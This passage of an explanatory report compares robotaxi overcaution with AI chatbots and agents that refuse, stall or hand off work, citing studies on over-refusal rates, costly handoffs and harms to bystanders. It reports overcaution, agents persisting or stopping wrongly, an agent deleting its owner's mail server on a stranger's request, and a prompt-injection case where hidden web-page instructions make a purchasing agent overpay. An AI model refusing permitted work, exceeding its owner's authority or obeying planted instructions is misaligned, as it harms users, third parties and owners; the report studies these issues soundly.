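MotorBiscuit, a motoring website, linked the new style to violations in which Waymos passed stopped school buses, including 19 reported by schools in Austin. It offered no evidence that assertiveness was the cause. A vehicle could make the same mistake because it didn't recognise the bus's signals.

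Crash rates don't settle whether the change helped people travelling behind the vehicles. Fewer hesitant stops could explain some of the recent improvement in Waymo's rear-end injury figures, but so could chance, other software updates or expansion into new cities.

### Which remedies have before-and-after data

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms at Cruise and Zoox | Company data on the fixes that NHTSA has seen, without public figures |
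| May Mobility's lower parameter | One crash before the change, and no crash rates |
| Braking that considers the vehicle behind | Simulation |
| Earlier slowing, clearer signals and better stopping places | Calculations and simulation, but no comparison on the road |
| Courtesy and social value orientation | Simulation and recordings of human drivers |
| Planners that share risk | Simulation with road users who don't react |
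| Waymo's more assertive driving | Crash rates over time, which also reflect other changes |

Companies could improve this evidence without waiting for more crashes. After each braking update, they could publish how often their vehicles braked hard when there was no hazard and how often they braked too late for a real one, alongside the same figures for the old software on the same roads.

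## Which lessons hold for other AI systems

A chatbot's developers can make the same mistake as a robotaxi company that counts only the collisions its vehicles cause. The mistake is possible with any system that meets three conditions: its developers score it on the harm that people attribute to it, other people or other software have to react to what it does, and it has a default, such as stopping, refusing or handing over to a person, that the developers score as harmless.

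If any one of these conditions is missing, the problem mostly disappears. A program that sorts one person's photographs can stop halfway without inconveniencing anyone else. Engineers who test a hospital alarm for false alarms as well as missed emergencies already count the harm from excessive caution. When all three conditions hold, the system has the fault-only objective described earlier, which doesn't reward choosing the default that is easiest on other people.

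A chatbot's user is a partial exception, because a user who gets no useful answer can cancel a subscription, which costs the developer money. But someone the user was trying to help can't do that. Suppose a carer asks how far apart to give two medicines, the chatbot only advises seeing a doctor, and the patient misses a dose overnight. The patient may never have used the chatbot and will probably never hear of the refusal.

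### What is harder to measure away from the road

Harm from a chatbot's refusal can be harder to trace than harm from a car's braking, because the person refused may act on it the next day, in a way that no log records. A driver behind a braking car reacts within a couple of seconds, and a collision leaves two damaged vehicles in the same place.

Road researchers also have miles as a common unit. A developer can count refusals per thousand conversations, but one conversation may be about a recipe and the next about an overdose, so the rate is a poor measure of harm. Developers have no agreed human benchmark either. A chatbot that declines a medical question looks worse than a helpful pharmacist but better than a website that gives the wrong dose.

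Public reporting is also limited. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that databases of AI incidents record harms only after they become public, and expect reporting to stay scarce because companies worry about their reputations. A refusal that left one patient worse off at home would rarely reach such a database.

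### Language models that refuse

Researchers measure mistaken refusals with collections of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The results depend heavily on the collection. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older collection, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Neither range estimates how often models refuse ordinary users, because the people who wrote the prompts were trying to provoke refusals.

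A refusal may come from a separate filter rather than from the model itself. On OR-Bench-Hard, another hard collection, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-caution came from the filter, and retraining the model wouldn't have removed that share. Investigators of a needless stop by a robotaxi also have to work out which component caused it.

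Some refusals are harder to classify as mistakes. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without proper authority, and compared the results with a control condition. The table gives the share of requests that three of the models helped with.

| Model | Rule imposed without legitimate authority | Control condition | Difference |
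|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 70.3% | 33.5% | 36.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.9% | 2.9% | 51.0 points |
| GPT-5.4-thinking | 17.2% | 0.0% | 17.2 points |

Grok-4 helped most often, but Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished best between the two kinds of rule. GPT-5.4-thinking never helped anyone evade a rule in the control condition, so a developer who counted only that result would judge it the safest of the three. But it also failed to help more than four in five people against an authority that had no right to impose the rule. A developer therefore needs to count both results, just as a robotaxi company needs to count both needless stops and missed cyclists.

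These studies measured refusals but not what happened to the people refused. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users continued the conversation. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers an almost identical one. Kireyev searched two large public collections of conversations for such cases, considered only prompts that moderation software had scored as at least slightly risky, and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

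Seven of the 13 samples large enough for a precise estimate showed a drop of between 3 and 17 percentage points after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop, and later versions from November 2023 and January 2024 had smaller ones.

Comparing near-identical prompts matters as much for measuring the effect of refusals as comparing similar roads does for crash rates. Users of a model called Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The gap fell to about 3 points once Kireyev controlled for what they had asked, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway.

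Even so, a user who leaves hasn't necessarily come to harm. They may have found the answer elsewhere, dropped a bad idea or turned to a less careful model, and the logs don't record which. Staying isn't proof of a good outcome either, since in the GPT-3.5-turbo sample 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The data also come from older models on sites popular with enthusiasts. They show that people react to refusals, which is one of the three conditions, but they don't measure the size of any later harm.

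A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users, a day after the system refused their requests, whether they had found what they needed and whether anyone else had been depending on it. This survey would avoid the ethical problems that Kireyev identifies with an experiment that deliberately answered risky prompts.

### Software agents that stop partway

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing code or changing a booking. An agent that stops partway can't make further mistakes, but someone has to deal with the unfinished task. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for agents, lists inaction and missed opportunities as harms, along with time wasted on review and debugging.

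*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats handing a decision to a person as a choice between two costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's answer is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong answer and L the cost of the person's time. The agent should hand over when

(1 − p)W > L.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure its action is right, a mistake would cost the company $100, and a review costs $5. The expected cost of acting is $10, so the agent should ask for a review. But if waiting for the review would also cost a customer $8, asking costs $13 and the agent should act. If a mistake would also cost the customer $50, the expected cost of acting rises to $15 and the agent should ask. Counting everyone's costs can therefore favour either choice, as it can with braking.

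Some of the models tested overestimated their own accuracy and others underestimated it, and the direction of the error varied with the subject. Training on worked examples of reasoning brought one model close to the best decisions for the costs it was given, but that model wouldn't have accounted for a cost to the customer that nobody had included.

Unlike an overcautious robotaxi, many coding agents carry on when they should stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave agents tasks that a persistent fault made impossible to finish. In 98.6% of the runs in which they had no special way to call for help, they gathered enough evidence to recognise the fault, typically after seven or eight steps, but they tended to carry on. Giving them a tool for escalating to a person reduced this substantially, but created a risk that they would hand over too early when they could have got past the fault. The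 experiment measured when agents stopped but did not measure how much work they left for other people.

*The Handoff Tax*, a 2026 study of coding agents, gives some idea of that work. A weaker, cheaper model began each task and a stronger one took over partway. When the stronger model inherited the unfinished work and the whole conversation, it recovered less than half of its usual advantage in quality. The total cost was about four times that of the weaker model alone for a pair of Claude models, and about six times for a pair of GPT models. For the Claude pair, discarding everything and starting again was cheaper and solved more tasks.

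Half-finished work can therefore be worse than none. But both workers were models, and whoever ran them would normally pay for both, so the study measures the operator's own loss from the handover, not harm to other people. A colleague who inherits a half-edited program from someone else's agent might lose as much time, or less if a person is better at spotting where the agent went wrong.

An AI agent's frequent requests for help can also do harm. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. A needless request then makes it more likely that a dangerous one will get through, much as drivers might learn to ignore brake lights that come on for no reason. The resulting mistake may hurt people other than the reviewer or the agent's owner.

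The reviewer may still get the blame. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zones" for arrangements in which human operators are held liable for failures they couldn't have prevented. The law may expect someone who receives a failing task at the last moment to have been ready for it, just as it may expect a driver to be ready when the car ahead stops without warning.

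### Scoring an agent by what others can still do

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to build other people's prospects into the score itself. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start with an agent that earns a reward r₁ at each step. When it finishes, leaving the world in a state s′, its final reward becomes

α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V)V(s′).

Here V(s′) is how well somebody else could expect to do from that state onwards. It is uncertain who will come next or what they will want, so the agent sums over several possible versions of V, each weighted by its probability P(V). The factor γ discounts the future, and α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". When α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. Raising α₂ has much the same effect as raising λ in the driving objectives described earlier.

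In one example, two agents on a grid each have to make a box in a locked factory, and there is only one key. Every step subtracts a point, so all the scores are negative. Both agents move at the same time, so this version of the formula adds the second agent's rewards as they occur instead of estimating them at the end.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
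|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to make the first return it. The first agent's own task gave it no reason to take that extra step. Raising the weight above 1 brings no further overall benefit and only changes which agent has to wait.

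A high weight can even cause harm. In another example, an agent that cares ten times as much about a neighbour's garden as about itself or a third agent loses 50 points building a fence, and the third agent has to take a longer route. Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than at the start but gives no credit for leaving them better off. They warn that under this rule an agent might still cause harm and then do just enough good to cancel it out.

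The researchers tested these ideas only on small simulated grids, where they supplied the values of V and the other agents followed fixed habits. They had no method for learning realistic values, or for comparing rewards that different people measure on different scales. The formula can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end. A system designed to be considerate could therefore stall, which is one of the behaviours the design was meant to prevent.

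A newer measure doesn't require knowing what other people want. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, estimate how much a bystander's own actions affect where the bystander ends up, a quantity called empowerment. If J is the bystander's total empowerment over a run, the harm done by an assistant is

J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant).

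Researchers trained assistants to help one user on 400 randomly generated grids, each with a bystander whom the training ignored. The assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. In some runs, the assistant stopped on the square the bystander needed to reach and stayed there, rather like a robotaxi that makes a fallback stop in a traffic lane.

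In other cases, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because moving the box would not have helped the user. Whether that counts as harm depends on the comparison. The reference assistant moved at random, so it would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the one that left the box alone made the bystander no worse off.

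Yang and colleagues then tried giving the user and the bystander equal weight. Of 106 grids where the original objective had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did worse. The researchers know of no correct way to set the weights. The grids were only five squares across, so the results show that an ordinary objective can cause the problem, but not how common the problem is among assistants in use.

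### Harm to people outside the delegation

When someone delegates authority to an AI agent, its actions can affect people who had no part in the arrangement. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this the externality of action. In their example, a company's purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page containing hidden instructions to ignore a rival supplier. The agent then places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before anyone checks. The company overpays, and the rival, which never dealt with the agent, loses sales.

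A court can't make anyone pay for such harm until somebody traces its cause. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways tracing can fail. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but unclear about which step mattered, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better records would solve only the first two problems. An organisation can prepare for the third by deciding in advance who will be responsible for the outcome.

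After the crash on US 101, everyone at least knew which vehicle had stopped, but records of what other AI systems did are often incomplete, even in simple cases. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which obtains sensitive data from an outside service. The log shows the second agent's request but not who started the chain. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured agent that checks prices millions of times an hour and slows a service down for its other users. The company running the service can see the traffic but can't tell whose agent it is.

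People who do trace the harm may have nowhere to take a complaint. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how agents' activity is monitored, two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and one clearly described how an affected person could challenge such an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose unusually detailed documents, and companies may have procedures they don't publish, so the counts can't show how many agents lack a remedy.

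Most of this work concerns agents that do something wrong. Excessive caution is probably even harder to trace, because a log records the orders an agent placed but seldom those it should have placed. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe system, so a developer can't rule out the problem by testing each agent separately. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, nobody has measured the average harm from an unreviewed action or how far its errors spread.

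### Why caution may still be right

Many refusals and halts protect people. The models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* refused most of the prompts in the harmful collections, and training them to refuse less in general could remove some of that protection. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to. Stopping to check with the owner would have taken a few minutes. When an action is hard to reverse and a delay would do little harm, a system should often stop even if continuing is probably right.

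A duty to prevent all downstream harm would also have no obvious limit. A chatbot's answer may affect the user's family, their employer and strangers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that in a system of many agents, a chain of responsibility may have no unique, logical end. Developers might decide it was safest to offer nothing if they had to answer for every link in that chain.

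The test of contribution used for crashes sets a reasonable limit, because it covers only what the system could sensibly have done differently at the time. A robotaxi can detect a motorcyclist ten metres behind and predict fairly well the result of braking hard. A chatbot usually can't predict what a user will do in the week after it refuses a request. The chatbot's developer therefore has a weaker duty in a single conversation, but may still have a duty to act if thousands of conversations show the same pattern.

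Counting other people's reactions can also become an excuse for unsafe behaviour. A user might threaten to do something worse unless the model helps, or a developer might reason that anyone refused will ask a less careful model. Either argument could be true in a particular case, but together they could justify answering almost anything. Kireyev's results show how a company could be tempted to refuse less if it counted every departing user as a harm. Kireyev warns against using the method to maximise engagement alone.

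A ranking like the one proposed for braking avoids much of this danger. The developer first decides what the system must not do, whatever anyone threatens, and then chooses the response that burdens other people least. A chatbot that won't give a dose can say so at once and point to a pharmacy that is open at night. An agent that has to stop halfway can restore the files it changed, or list the changes so that whoever takes over doesn't have to work them out.
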